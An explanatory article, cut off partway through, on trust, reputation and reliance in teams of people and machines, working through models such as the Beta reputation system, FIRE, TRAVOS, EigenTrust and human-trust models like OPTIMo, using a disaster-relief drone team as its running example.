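# Trust and Reputation Models for Teams of People and Machines

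## What do trust, reputation and reliance mean in a team of people and machines?

Trust and reputation models estimate how far one member of a system can count on another. Computer scientists developed one family of these models for software agents, which are programs that act on somebody's behalf and often have to choose partners they have never dealt with. Researchers in engineering and psychology developed another family to predict how much a person will trust an automated system such as an autopilot or a factory controller. A mixed team, in which at least one person and one machine work on a shared task, poses both problems. Its people must decide when to accept a machine's output, and its machines may have to decide whose input to act on.

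One of the main examples in *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, 2021) is disaster relief. Drones photograph the area, people and computer-vision programs classify the pictures together, other people pick out targets for food deliveries, and planning agents help to allocate those targets to a second set of drones. In a smaller version, one drone photographs a flooded district. Two people and a classifier, a program that gives each image a label such as "dry" or "flooded", label the images. A planning agent, a program that turns the labels into a schedule, proposes deliveries, and a third person, the coordinator, approves or rejects each one.

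Suppose a food parcel lands in the water. The drone may have sent a blurred image. The classifier may have mistaken brown water for a ploughed field, and a tired labeller may have confirmed the error. Or the labels may have been correct, but the planning agent used yesterday's. The coordinator, who approved the drop, sees only that it failed. Ramchurn and colleagues describe the same problem in the full-size chain. Errors can enter at every step, but often only the final output is visible, which makes it hard, both computationally and legally, to decide which person or machine is liable.

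### The basic terms

The trustor is the member who trusts, and the trustee is the member being trusted. Either can be a person or a machine. Trust is the trustor's estimate, in a given situation, of how likely the trustee is to do what the task requires. Trustworthiness is how likely the trustee actually is to do it. If the classifier labels 90 images in 100 correctly, its trustworthiness is 90%, even if one labeller estimates 99% and the other 60%. *Trusting in computer systems* (Harbison, 1997) argued that most uses of the word "trust" in computing meant trustworthiness.

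Published definitions of trust vary a good deal. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as an attitude that an agent will help to achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines it as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will return a favour, even though it could gain more by defecting. All three definitions include an expectation about the trustee's conduct, which is the part a model can most easily quantify.

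Reliance is what the trustor does: accepting an output, checking it, overriding it or delegating the whole task. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so either can occur without the other. An operator who trusts an automated controller may have no time to engage it. A coordinator who doubts the planning agent may approve its proposal anyway because forty more are waiting. Mayer and colleagues describe a related case, in which an employee cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Counting the coordinator's approvals therefore measures reliance and gives only indirect evidence of trust.

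Reputation is a shared assessment of a trustee that draws on the records or reports of many others. In the online systems that Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) survey, parties rate each other after a transaction, and the pooled ratings yield a score that helps the next party decide whether to deal. A witness report is one member's account of another's past conduct, which contributes to such a pool. People also pass on reputations without software. A labeller who joins the relief team on its third day will hear about the classifier before using it. If the first two days were sunny, those reports may accurately describe how it performs in sunshine but be useless for judging how it performs in rain.

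Calibration is the match between trust, or a member's stated confidence, and actual reliability. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well differences in trust track differences in capability; it is poor when a machine gets much worse and the trustor's estimate barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If the classifier is excellent on roads and poor on rooftops but a labeller has one overall opinion of it, the labeller's trust has low functional specificity. It also has low temporal specificity if that opinion doesn't change when cloud comes in.

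Lee and See compare cases in which people's reliance on a machine did not match its trustworthiness. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost benefits that the controllers could have brought. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automated navigation system malfunctioned, but the crew kept relying on it and did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, and over-reliance means accepting incorrect output. Writers on automation often call the broader failures "disuse" and "misuse".

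Even a person whose trust in a machine is well calibrated must still decide how much to rely on it. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) discusses Chiou and Lee's argument that a person may sensibly rely on an AI system that performs worse than they would, if this frees their attention for something more important. For example, a labeller who knows the classifier's exact error rate might still let it label all the images of empty fields.

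### Two lines of research

Work on trust in software agents has a fairly clear starting point in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling. It set out to give artificial agents an explicit way of reasoning about trust. Until then, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of agents that share a world and affect one another, had mostly assumed that agents could be trusted. Marsh quotes a 1985 statement that agents in one such model had to be "known to be trustworthy". This assumption was tolerable in a laboratory but would fail outside it, where some agents might be malicious.

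Marsh's formalism separates an agent's general trust in another agent from its trust in that agent in a particular situation, and compares the situational trust with a threshold for cooperating. The threshold depends on risk and the other agent's competence. Marsh tested the formalism on simple artificial agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Marsh notes that human partners would make the reasoning even more complex.

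Ten years later the field had grown enough for Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings to survey it. Its typical setting was an open system, such as an electronic marketplace, where agents with different owners come and go. They divide the work into individual-level and system-level trust. Individual-level trust is an agent's own belief about a partner, which it can form from direct dealings, from other agents' reports or from reasoning about the partner's motives. System-level trust comes from rules that leave little room for cheating. In an open auction, for instance, the auctioneer cannot tamper with bids that everybody has heard. Like the manager who keeps two distrustful employees cooperating, such rules reduce the need for the parties to trust each other.

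Choosing a partner remained the central problem. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) still describes the models as ways for agents to evaluate potential partners. The models also grew complicated as designers tried to handle more attacks and circumstances. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter from a later textbook on trust, says they have become indecipherable to anyone without a doctorate in mathematics. That may not matter much when only programs use the models, but it matters more when the coordinator has to understand why the planning agent discounts a labeller's answers.

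The other line of research began with people supervising machines. Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people, and Muir developed the idea from 1987 on. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson's (2018) summary of the resulting account, the operator first builds an accurate mental model that makes the system's behaviour understandable and predictable, then considers whether the system performs its tasks correctly. Lee and See cite Muir for the idea of calibration, and their review brought this work together with the research on trust between people.

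An operator in these studies usually has one machine available and decides when to use it, while an agent in a marketplace chooses among many possible partners. The relief team's coordinator does not quite fit either case, because the other five members are already in place, any of them would be difficult to replace in the middle of a flood, and the coordinator receives their joint work for approval.

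### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to three qualities that a trustor perceives in a trustee. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so colleagues may trust an engineer to do an analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, so a well-meaning mentor who knows nothing about the company can do real damage to someone's career.

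Both lines of research kept ability as a part of trust. The agent research also kept a thin form of integrity, defined as whether an agent is honest and does what it says it will do. Reciprocation mostly replaced benevolence, though an agent may reciprocate purely out of self-interest.

Lee and See adapted all three to automation as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). Performance corresponds closely to ability. Process and purpose correspond less closely to integrity and benevolence, because a classifier has no principles or goodwill of its own; any goodwill belongs to its designers. Mayer and colleagues also limited their definition of trust to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so a strict reading of it excludes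 the classifier.

### Who trusts whom

Trust in a mixed team can run in five directions, and the relief team has all of them.

- Person to machine: a labeller decides whether to accept the classifier's label. Most research on trust in automation concerns this direction.
- Machine to person: the two labellers disagree about an image, and the planning agent has to weigh their answers. A machine's estimate of how far it can count on a person, or on another machine, goes by the name of artificial trust.
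- Machine to machine: the planning agent gives the classifier's labels less weight when the drone's camera is dirty. This is the territory of Marsh and the multi-agent surveys.
- Person to person: the coordinator knows that one labeller is careful and the other is fast. The model of Mayer and colleagues describes this case.
- Member to whole team: the coordinator asks whether proposals from this team, however it arrived at them, are good enough to approve without a second look.

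Trust in a team as a whole may not be just the sum of trust in its members. Lee and See report a workplace study in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how supported and justly treated they felt. The parallel is loose, because a team of people and machines is much smaller than a company. Marsh had already seen the difficulty of treating groups as single entities and left it to future work.

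Trust in one direction also affects trust in another. If one labeller tells the other that the classifier cannot be right about rooftops, the listener's trust in the speaker affects their trust in the classifier. The National Academies committee thought this kind of reputation and gossip might become more prominent as AI systems take on more autonomous roles. It also warned that studies of pairs are still necessary but can show only a limited amount about how trust spreads through a network.

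### Several people with several machines

Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings say that the people and machines in a trustworthy partnership should be able to rely on each other, organise themselves to use each other's strengths and make up for each other's weaknesses, and answer for what they do. They say research has seldom looked at the teams where this is hardest. Many studies cover conflicts between machines, for example through automated negotiation, but very few cover conflicts between people and machines, particularly with several of each. Failure had also received too little attention. A 2014 framework from Jennings, Ramchurn and others, for systems in which neither people nor machines are always in charge, did not explicitly consider how to manage a failure by either.

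This sort of conflict can arise even when nothing is wrong with the machine. The National Academies committee observed that people may distrust an AI system because it acts on a broader range of information than they have, which makes its goals seem to differ from theirs. For example, the planning agent might pass over the village the coordinator can see from the window because the agent has more urgent requests from the next valley.

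Ramchurn and colleagues illustrate failure with an invented earthquake response. David operates a swarm of 1,000 small drones while Tom drives around verifying what they report. David sees a fire warning on his screen for an industrial area where the swarm has lost a third of its drones, and he assumes that the fire destroyed them. Then Tom radios from the site that all is clear. He admits that he asked the swarm to scout there but denies that the crash is his fault. Separate trust scores for Tom and the swarm would not establish what caused the loss. Somebody would have to trace it back through both men's decisions and the drones' behaviour.

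Experiments have done little to fill the gap. Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams, from papers dated before April 2025, in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* They searched only for the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant, so they will have missed work under other labels, such as human-robot teaming. Of the 54 studies, 34 paired one person with one AI system. The rest put several people with one system or one person with several systems, and none put several people with several systems.

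## How do multi-agent reputation models turn a record into a score?

Models for software agents usually start from a record of how often a trustee has done what it should. Suppose the relief team's planning agent has compared ten of a labeller's answers with later photographs and found eight right and two wrong. A useful score has to allow for the length of this record as well as the fraction of right answers, 0.8. If the score were the fraction alone, a labeller with one right answer out of one would outrank a colleague with 99 out of 100. The score often also has to allow for evidence that is old, second-hand or dishonest.

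### Counting successes and failures

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) treats the trustee as having an unknown probability of success, p. It represents what the record shows about p with a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 that is higher at more plausible values of p. The curve's height at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), where the parameters α and β set its shape. Before there is any evidence, both parameters equal 1 and the curve is flat, which means every value of p is equally plausible (a uniform prior). Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β.

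The score is the mean of the curve, α / (α + β). After r successes and s failures it is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), so eight successes and two failures give 9/12 = 0.75. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, which pulls the scores of short records towards 0.5 and barely changes those of long ones. The labeller with one right answer out of one now scores 0.67, and the colleague with 99 out of 100 scores 0.98.

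The width of the curve measures how uncertain the score is. A record of 80 successes and 20 failures has the same fraction of successes as a record of 8 and 2, and nearly the same score, but its curve is only a third as wide.

| Record | Score (mean) | Standard deviation | Probability that p is within 0.1 of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.50 | 0.29 | 20% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.75 | 0.12 | 58% |
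| 80 successes, 20 failures | 0.79 | 0.04 | 99% |

Jøsang and Ismail thought the full curve unsuitable for human users, so their system shows people only the mean, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. A coordinator could not tell from that number whether a labeller had ten checked answers or a hundred.

An outcome can be part success and part failure, so a half-satisfied buyer can enter 0.5 of each. A large transaction can also count for more than a small one, which makes it harder for a seller to build a reputation from small sales.

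### Letting old evidence fade

A trustee may get better or worse over time, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the running totals of successes and failures by this factor. With a factor of 1, all outcomes count equally, and with a factor of 0, only the latest counts. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it has a weight of 0.9, and the one ten before the latest has a weight of about 0.35.

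In one example, a trustee succeeds 25 times and then fails 25 times. Without forgetting, its score falls slowly and reaches 0.5 only at the last failure. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 at the seventh failure and ends at 0.14. But this faster response requires a permanently short memory. The success and failure totals can never add up to more than ten outcomes, so even a flawless trustee cannot score above 0.92, and the uncertainty never falls as low as it would with a hundred remembered outcomes.

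### Drawing on four kinds of evidence

An agent that has just arrived has no record of any other agent. In *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt designed FIRE, a model that combines four sources of information, in the hope that at least one will be available.

- Direct interaction: the trustor's own ratings of past dealings, from −1 to +1, with separate ratings for matters such as quality and delivery.
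- Role: rules that the trustor's owner writes in advance. One sample rule expects an ordinary seller to deliver slightly lower quality than agreed (−0.2) and gives that expectation little influence (0.3). Another expects a government seller to deliver what it agreed, with an influence of 0.9.
- Witness reports: ratings from other agents that have dealt with the trustee. The trustor asks its acquaintances, and those with no ratings to offer refer it to others.
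- References: ratings that past partners gave the trustee, which the trustee stores and presents itself, much as a job applicant does. A sensible trustee presents only its best ones, so they probably flatter it.

For every source except role, FIRE averages the ratings and gives recent ones more weight. It then multiplies two numbers to get the reliability of that average. The first rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 as ratings accumulate, reaching 1 at ten ratings in the published experiments. The second is 1 minus half the average distance between the ratings and their mean, so it falls when the ratings disagree. Suppose a trustor has rated a classifier +1 four times and −1 once. If all five ratings have equal weight, their mean is 0.6, the two numbers are 0.5 and 0.68, and the reliability is 0.34.

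The overall score is a weighted average of the four sources. Each source's weight is its reliability multiplied by a coefficient that the user sets. Huynh and colleagues used 2 for direct interaction, 4 for role, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. If no role rule applies, witness reports on the same classifier average 0.2 with a reliability of 0.8, and its supplier presents ten perfect references, the score is 0.54. The weights are 0.68 for direct interaction, 0.8 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. The ten hand-picked references receive the highest possible reliability because they are numerous and all agree, so only their low coefficient limits their effect on the score.

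Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of one service: 10 good, 55 ordinary, 25 erratic and 10 bad. Groups of 500 consumers chose among nearby providers, each group using a different method, and each interaction gave the consumer between −10 and +10 units of utility. When the market stayed the same, consumers using FIRE averaged about 7 units, while those choosing at random averaged about 0. When providers and consumers could come, go, move and change their behaviour, FIRE's average was about 5. SPORAS, an older centralised model that treats everybody's ratings alike, sometimes did little better than random choice. Service got worse with distance, so a distant consumer's rating was a poor guide, and FIRE benefited from giving more weight to a consumer's own experience.

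Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt's companion paper, *FIRE*, reports that the model earned about 40% more utility than SPORAS. It also found that witness reports helped for roughly the first 40 interactions, after which consumers relying on their own experience caught up. References added 1.5 units on the first interaction and kept their users ahead for 44 interactions. Later they occasionally did slight harm because they overstated the providers' quality. The role rules had the largest coefficient, but neither paper tested them separately, because such rules depend so heavily on the application.

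These gains came from choosing better providers out of many, which the relief team's coordinator can't do. The simulated agents also reported their ratings honestly, which Huynh and colleagues acknowledged was unrealistic for the open systems they had in mind.

### Deciding which witnesses to believe

The Beta system combines honest reports by adding up all the reported successes and, separately, all the failures. To guard against unreliable witnesses, Jøsang and Ismail shrink each report according to the witness's own reputation. A report of eight successes and two failures counts almost in full if the witness has a flawless record of 1,000 dealings. The same report shrinks to about 0.7 of a success and 0.2 of a failure if the witness has three good dealings and three bad, and it counts for nothing if the witness has no record.

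This method treats an agent's good conduct as evidence that its reports about others are accurate. But an excellent labeller may be bad at judging classifiers, and a reliable seller may have reasons to give a competitor an unfairly low rating.

*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) presents TRAVOS, a model that instead judges each witness by its past reports. TRAVOS also uses the beta distribution for the trustor's own experience. The trustor asks for reports only if that experience leaves it too uncertain, meaning the probability that p lies within a chosen distance of the score is below a threshold.

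Suppose the relief team borrows a second classifier, and a labeller who has used it elsewhere reports eight successes and two failures. The mean of this report, 0.75, falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. The planning agent looks up every earlier occasion when this labeller gave a report in the same band and the agent then used the tool. If there were ten, and the tool worked on seven of them, the agent makes a new beta curve from those seven successes and three failures and measures how much of it lies inside the band. The result, 54%, is its estimate of the probability that the labeller's report is accurate. If the tools had worked only twice in ten, the estimate would be below 1%. A witness with no history starts at 20%, because the curve is flat and each of the five equal bands contains a fifth of it.

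TRAVOS then moves the report towards the flat curve that represents having no information, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. At an accuracy of 54%, the report moves a little under half of the way: its mean falls from 0.75 to 0.64 and its standard deviation grows from 0.12 to 0.20. The ten reported outcomes now count as roughly two successes and one failure. At an accuracy below 1%, they would count for almost nothing.

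Widening the curve protects the trustor from witnesses who exaggerate their experience. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a trustee with about 540 successes and 280 failures, a mean of 0.66. Adding a report of about 200 successes and 200 failures lowers the mean to 0.61, while adding a report of 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51. Without the widening, a liar could outweigh honest evidence by claiming larger numbers.

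TRAVOS wastes some information. Anyone who noticed that a witness always reports the opposite of the truth could recover the truth by reversing its reports, but TRAVOS only learns to ignore that witness.

To test TRAVOS, Teacy and colleagues simulated 101 providers whose true reliability ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of these providers estimated each one's reliability from the reports of 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied, reporting a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. For each mix of witnesses, the researchers measured the average gap between estimated and true reliability over 50 runs. They compared TRAVOS mainly with an extended Beta system that discards reports far from the majority view, and with a consumer who always guessed 0.5.

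When half of the 20 witnesses lied, both models beat a constant guess of 0.5. TRAVOS improved as the consumer gained experience of each witness, while the Beta system did not, because it learned nothing about individual witnesses. When all 20 lied, both models did worse than the constant guess, though TRAVOS did less badly. The Beta system did slightly better than TRAVOS only when every witness was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past interactions with each. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, suggest that the noise averaged out to zero, so the majority view was a good guide from the start.

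The consumer could also combine reports with direct experience. When half the witnesses lied and there were only ten past interactions with each, using the reports made the consumer's estimates worse for a while than direct experience alone. The problem disappeared at 20 interactions. Twenty is a modest number in a simulated market, but a labeller on a five-day relief mission may recommend fewer than 20 tools.

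### Computing one score for a whole network

FIRE and TRAVOS let two trustors reach different views of the same trustee. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina instead compute a single score for each member. They wanted to reduce the number of fake files in networks where users' computers, called peers, exchange files directly.

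For every other peer, each peer subtracts the number of bad downloads it received from the number of good ones and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides each result by their total, so that the trust it gives adds up to 1 and it can't give a friend unlimited trust. The scores come from repeated averaging. In each round, a peer's new score is the sum of the trust it receives from the others, with each contribution multiplied by the giver's current score.

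For example, three peers might start with a score of a third each. A divides its trust equally between B and C, B trusts only A, and C divides its trust equally between A and B. After one round the scores are 0.50 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.17 for C. After two rounds they are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, and they settle at 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Mathematicians call the settled list the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values, which gives the algorithm its name. The scores also describe a random walk, in which a visitor who kept moving from peer to peer, choosing each one in proportion to the current peer's trust, would spend 44% of the time at A.

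A group of malicious peers that trusted only each other would trap such a visitor. Kamvar and colleagues therefore give a fixed share of the score in every round to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. This reduces the group's advantage, as long as no pre-trusted peer belongs to it.

In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Another simulation had 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and malicious peers made up to 70% of the network. When the malicious peers acted individually, only around 10% of downloads were fake files. About half of those were unavoidable, because the simulation made honest peers supply a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. Peers chose whom to download from at random, in proportion to the scores, because always choosing the top scorer would have sent nearly all the traffic to one computer. They also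 reserved a 10% chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero.

EigenTrust scores are shares of a fixed total, so A's 0.44 does not mean that A succeeds 44% of the time. A group of three excellent peers could have the same scores as a group of three mediocre ones. A peer also assigns zero trust to both strangers and partners that have performed badly. These scores are enough for choosing between two download sources, but a coordinator deciding whether to approve a delivery without checking it needs to know how often such deliveries go wrong.

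The algorithm also assumes, as the Beta system does, that peers who supply good files give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this assumption, in which some malicious peers supply only genuine files and use the reputation they earn to promote partners that supply fakes.

### The case against a bare number

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to reducing trust to a number. They see trust as a structure of beliefs about the trustee, chiefly about its competence (whether it can do the task) and willingness (whether it will). The trustor also has beliefs about causes, which may be internal (in the trustee) or external (in its circumstances). A probability estimated from these beliefs does not preserve them, and the trustor needs them to decide what to do.

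Three labellers might each score 0.75 for different reasons. The first cannot tell brown water from a ploughed field and needs training. The second can, but rushes because the shift is nearly over, and needs a shorter shift. The third is careful and skilled but receives blurred images, and needs somebody to clean the drone's lens. A planning agent that has only the scores can do no more than give all three labellers' answers less weight.

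Castelfranchi and Falcone were replying in part to the economist Williamson, who argued that "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of commerce beyond calculated risk. They concede that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability. But they point out that a father worried about the young man accompanying his daughter asks his son about the man's character and upbringing, not for the probability of an assault. A theory of trust should explain why those facts matter to him and the colour of the man's car does not, and a probability alone does not explain this.

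Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *A Belief-Based Model of Trust*, add a belief that the trustee will do no harm. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, still call for a non-reductive definition of trust, which they apply to instruments and technologies as well as people.

Teacy (2005) argues in *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations* that treating trust as a probability lets us reason about it analytically. The probability concerns one particular action, so each skill needs its own score. A beta score is also practical because it needs only two counts, whereas somebody has to supply and update a theory of a labeller's motives.

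In a large market, a trustor can respond to a low score by switching to another provider, and the score alone is enough for that. The relief team can only train, rest or repair its members, so it needs to know what caused the low score. Willingness means little for a classifier, but its low score, like a labeller's, can have internal or external causes.

### What the models take for granted

All these models need outcomes that somebody can see and attribute to one agent. TRAVOS records whether a trustee fulfilled its contract, and EigenTrust relies on peers to recognise a fake file. In the relief team, four members contribute to each delivery. Suppose the drone, the classifier, a labeller and the planning agent are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error ruins the delivery. About 81% of deliveries will succeed. If the coordinator's software records every result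 for all four members, their scores will all approach 0.81. The same would happen if three members were always right and the fourth were right 81% of the time.

Some outcomes are never seen. If the classifier wrongly labels a dry field as flooded, the planning agent sends no parcel there and nobody discovers the mistake. These missing outcomes also weaken TRAVOS's check on witnesses, which depends on seeing what happened after each report.

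A past record is a guide to the future only if conduct is reasonably stable. TRAVOS assumes that behaviour does not change over time, which Teacy and colleagues call unsafe in many cases. A forgetting factor handles lasting change but works poorly when conditions come and go. If rain returns after a sunny week, a factor of 0.9 will already have erased most of what the team learned about the classifier on the last wet day. Adding up reports also assumes that the trustee treats everybody alike, but a labeller may take more care over images for the coordinator than for a program.

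Witnesses must also err independently. If ten witnesses each report eight successes and two failures from different sets of images, the total of 80 successes and 20 failures justifies cutting the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.04. If all ten watched the same ten images, the formula gives the same reduction, even though nine of the reports add no information. Members of a mixed team often share evidence, for instance when both labellers see the classifier's suggestion before they answer. Dependence can also be deliberate. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, two of whom had built up good ratings partly by praising each other.

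Finally, a record is useful only while it stays attached to the agent that earned it. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the system authenticates every member and that nobody can change identity, since a dishonest seller could otherwise escape a bad record by taking a new name. Machines can also present the reverse problem, because the classifier may keep its name and score after an overnight update replaces the program that earned that score.

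## How do models predict a person's trust in one machine, and in a team of several?

Reputation models estimate how reliable a trustee is, while models from research on people and automation predict how much a particular person will trust a machine, or whether that person will rely on it. If the classifier is right 90% of the time but one labeller rates their trust in it at 0.6, a good reputation score would be close to 0.9, and a good model of the labeller would predict 0.6.

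The coordinator can tell from the gap between the two numbers that this labeller will probably reject many correct labels. But a model can predict a person's trust perfectly without providing any evidence that the machine is trustworthy.

### Giving failures their own weight

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, started from three findings of earlier experiments: a person's trust depends heavily on its level a moment earlier, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as the person gains experience with the same machine. The beta distribution, which the Beta reputation system uses for a trustee's chance of success, can reproduce all three if it is changed so that each success adds a weight w_s to α and each failure adds a different weight w_f to β, with both weights specific to the person. The predicted trust is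 still α / (α + β).

With a uniform prior, nine successes and one failure give a predicted trust of 10/12, or 0.83, if both weights are 1. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, α is 10 and β is 4, so predicted trust is 10/14, or 0.71. A longer record doesn't remove the difference. For a machine that is right 90% of the time, predicted trust approaches 0.90 with equal weights and 0.75 with the triple weight. This gap would be a bias to correct in a reputation score, but in a model of a person's trust it describes someone who will never trust the machine as much as its record deserves.

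A failure also lowers predicted trust less as experience accumulates. With the triple weight, a failure after nine successes lowers it from 0.91 to 0.71, while a failure after 99 successes lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.96.

The width of the curve now shows how much the person's ratings vary around the predicted value, rather than how uncertain the machine's reliability is.

The model has four parameters for each person: the two weights and the starting values of α and β. It begins with values typical of earlier users and adjusts them to fit the new user's ratings. Guo and Yang tested it on existing data from 39 people, who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. The participants steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, with help from an imperfect detector, and rated their trust after every trial. For each participant, the model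 used data from the other 38 people, the participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A time-series model that Lee and Moray published in 1992 scored 0.101 on the same data. Frequent ratings helped more than longer initial training. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25th trial, while extending the initial training from 5 trials to 40 lowered the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. The comparison left out the simplest rule, repeating the person's last rating, which might have worked nearly as well for people whose trust had already settled.

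The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the expected pattern; "oscillators", whose ratings swung up and down; and four "disbelievers", who almost always reported very low trust. A better classifier would do little to raise the trust of a labeller in the last group.

Guo and Yang also assume that the machine's ability stays constant and that each task ends in a clear success or failure that the person sees at once. But a relief coordinator, for example, may wait hours to learn whether a parcel landed on dry ground. A later model, in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), updates the curve continually during a task. Its estimate of trust fell when a robot approached an obstacle too quickly, well before the task ended.

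### Inferring trust from behaviour

Asking people to rate their trust interrupts their work. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) presents OPTIMo, a model that also learns from what people do. It is for a supervisor who watches a robot and occasionally takes over the controls. OPTIMo treats the supervisor's trust as a hidden state, assigning a probability to every possible level of trust and revising those probabilities every few seconds.

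At each revision, the model first calculates the expected new level of trust as the old level plus a constant, a multiple of the robot's current performance and a multiple of the latest change in performance. It then checks this prediction against the supervisor's behaviour by calculating how likely the supervisor would have been to intervene at each possible level of trust. That likelihood also depends on whether trust has just fallen, on the supervisor's habits and on outside reasons for taking over, such as a new destination. The model lowers the probability of levels that make the observed behaviour unlikely.

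For example, suppose trust can only be low (0.3) or high (0.8), and the two are equally likely. This supervisor intervenes in 40% of time windows when trust is low and in 10% when it is high. After one intervention, the probability of low trust rises from 50% to 80%, and expected trust falls from 0.55 to 0.40. But if the robot had just received a new destination, the supervisor might have intervened in 90% of windows with low trust and 85% with high trust. The same intervention would then raise the probability of low trust only to 51%.

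OPTIMo can also use people's own reports of their trust when available. In Xu's study, people supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. Every five to ten seconds, the display prompted them to press a button to report whether they had gained trust, lost trust or felt no change, and after each session they gave a full rating of their trust. Some admitted to pressing the wrong button in haste, so OPTIMo allows for misclicks. Xu trained a separate version for each person, and these versions predicted the ratings more accurately than several earlier models.

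The share of a session that people spent intervening was strongly related to the trust they reported afterwards, while the robot's failures were only weakly related to it. This supports Xu's decision to treat interventions as evidence of trust. But when people in the same study repeated the scenarios, their trust ratings changed noticeably even though they intervened about as often as before, so interventions alone would not have revealed the change.

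A supervisor may also take over because they are confident in their own skill. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) therefore models trust and self-confidence together. It uses data from 340 participants to relate reliance to each combination of high or low trust and high or low self-confidence. A labeller who has little trust in the classifier may still accept its answers after making several mistakes of their own.

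Guo and Yang included OPTIMo in their comparison, where it had the largest error, 0.139, but their version used only the robot's performance history and left out interventions. The result supports their rule for updating trust from performance, but it doesn't show how well the full OPTIMo would have done.

### Planning around a person's trust

A machine can also use an estimate of trust to choose what to do next. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot to do this while clearing a table with a person. Their trust-POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, which the program estimates from the person's behaviour. It then chooses actions partly for their effect on that trust.

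The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object. The team earns or loses points according to the result.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Chance of success needed for letting the robot continue to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
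| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | Above 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | Above 75% |

Chen and colleagues assume that people follow this arithmetic loosely. In their formula, someone who gives the robot a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass lets it continue about 5% of the time, and someone who gives it a 90% chance does so about 86% of the time. This estimate rises with trust. To fit the model, they showed 222 people online videos of the robot and asked for a trust rating after each object. Including trust improved the prediction of people's choices only slightly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit for which higher is better, rose from −156.40 to −153.37, and the model with trust had more parameters to adjust.

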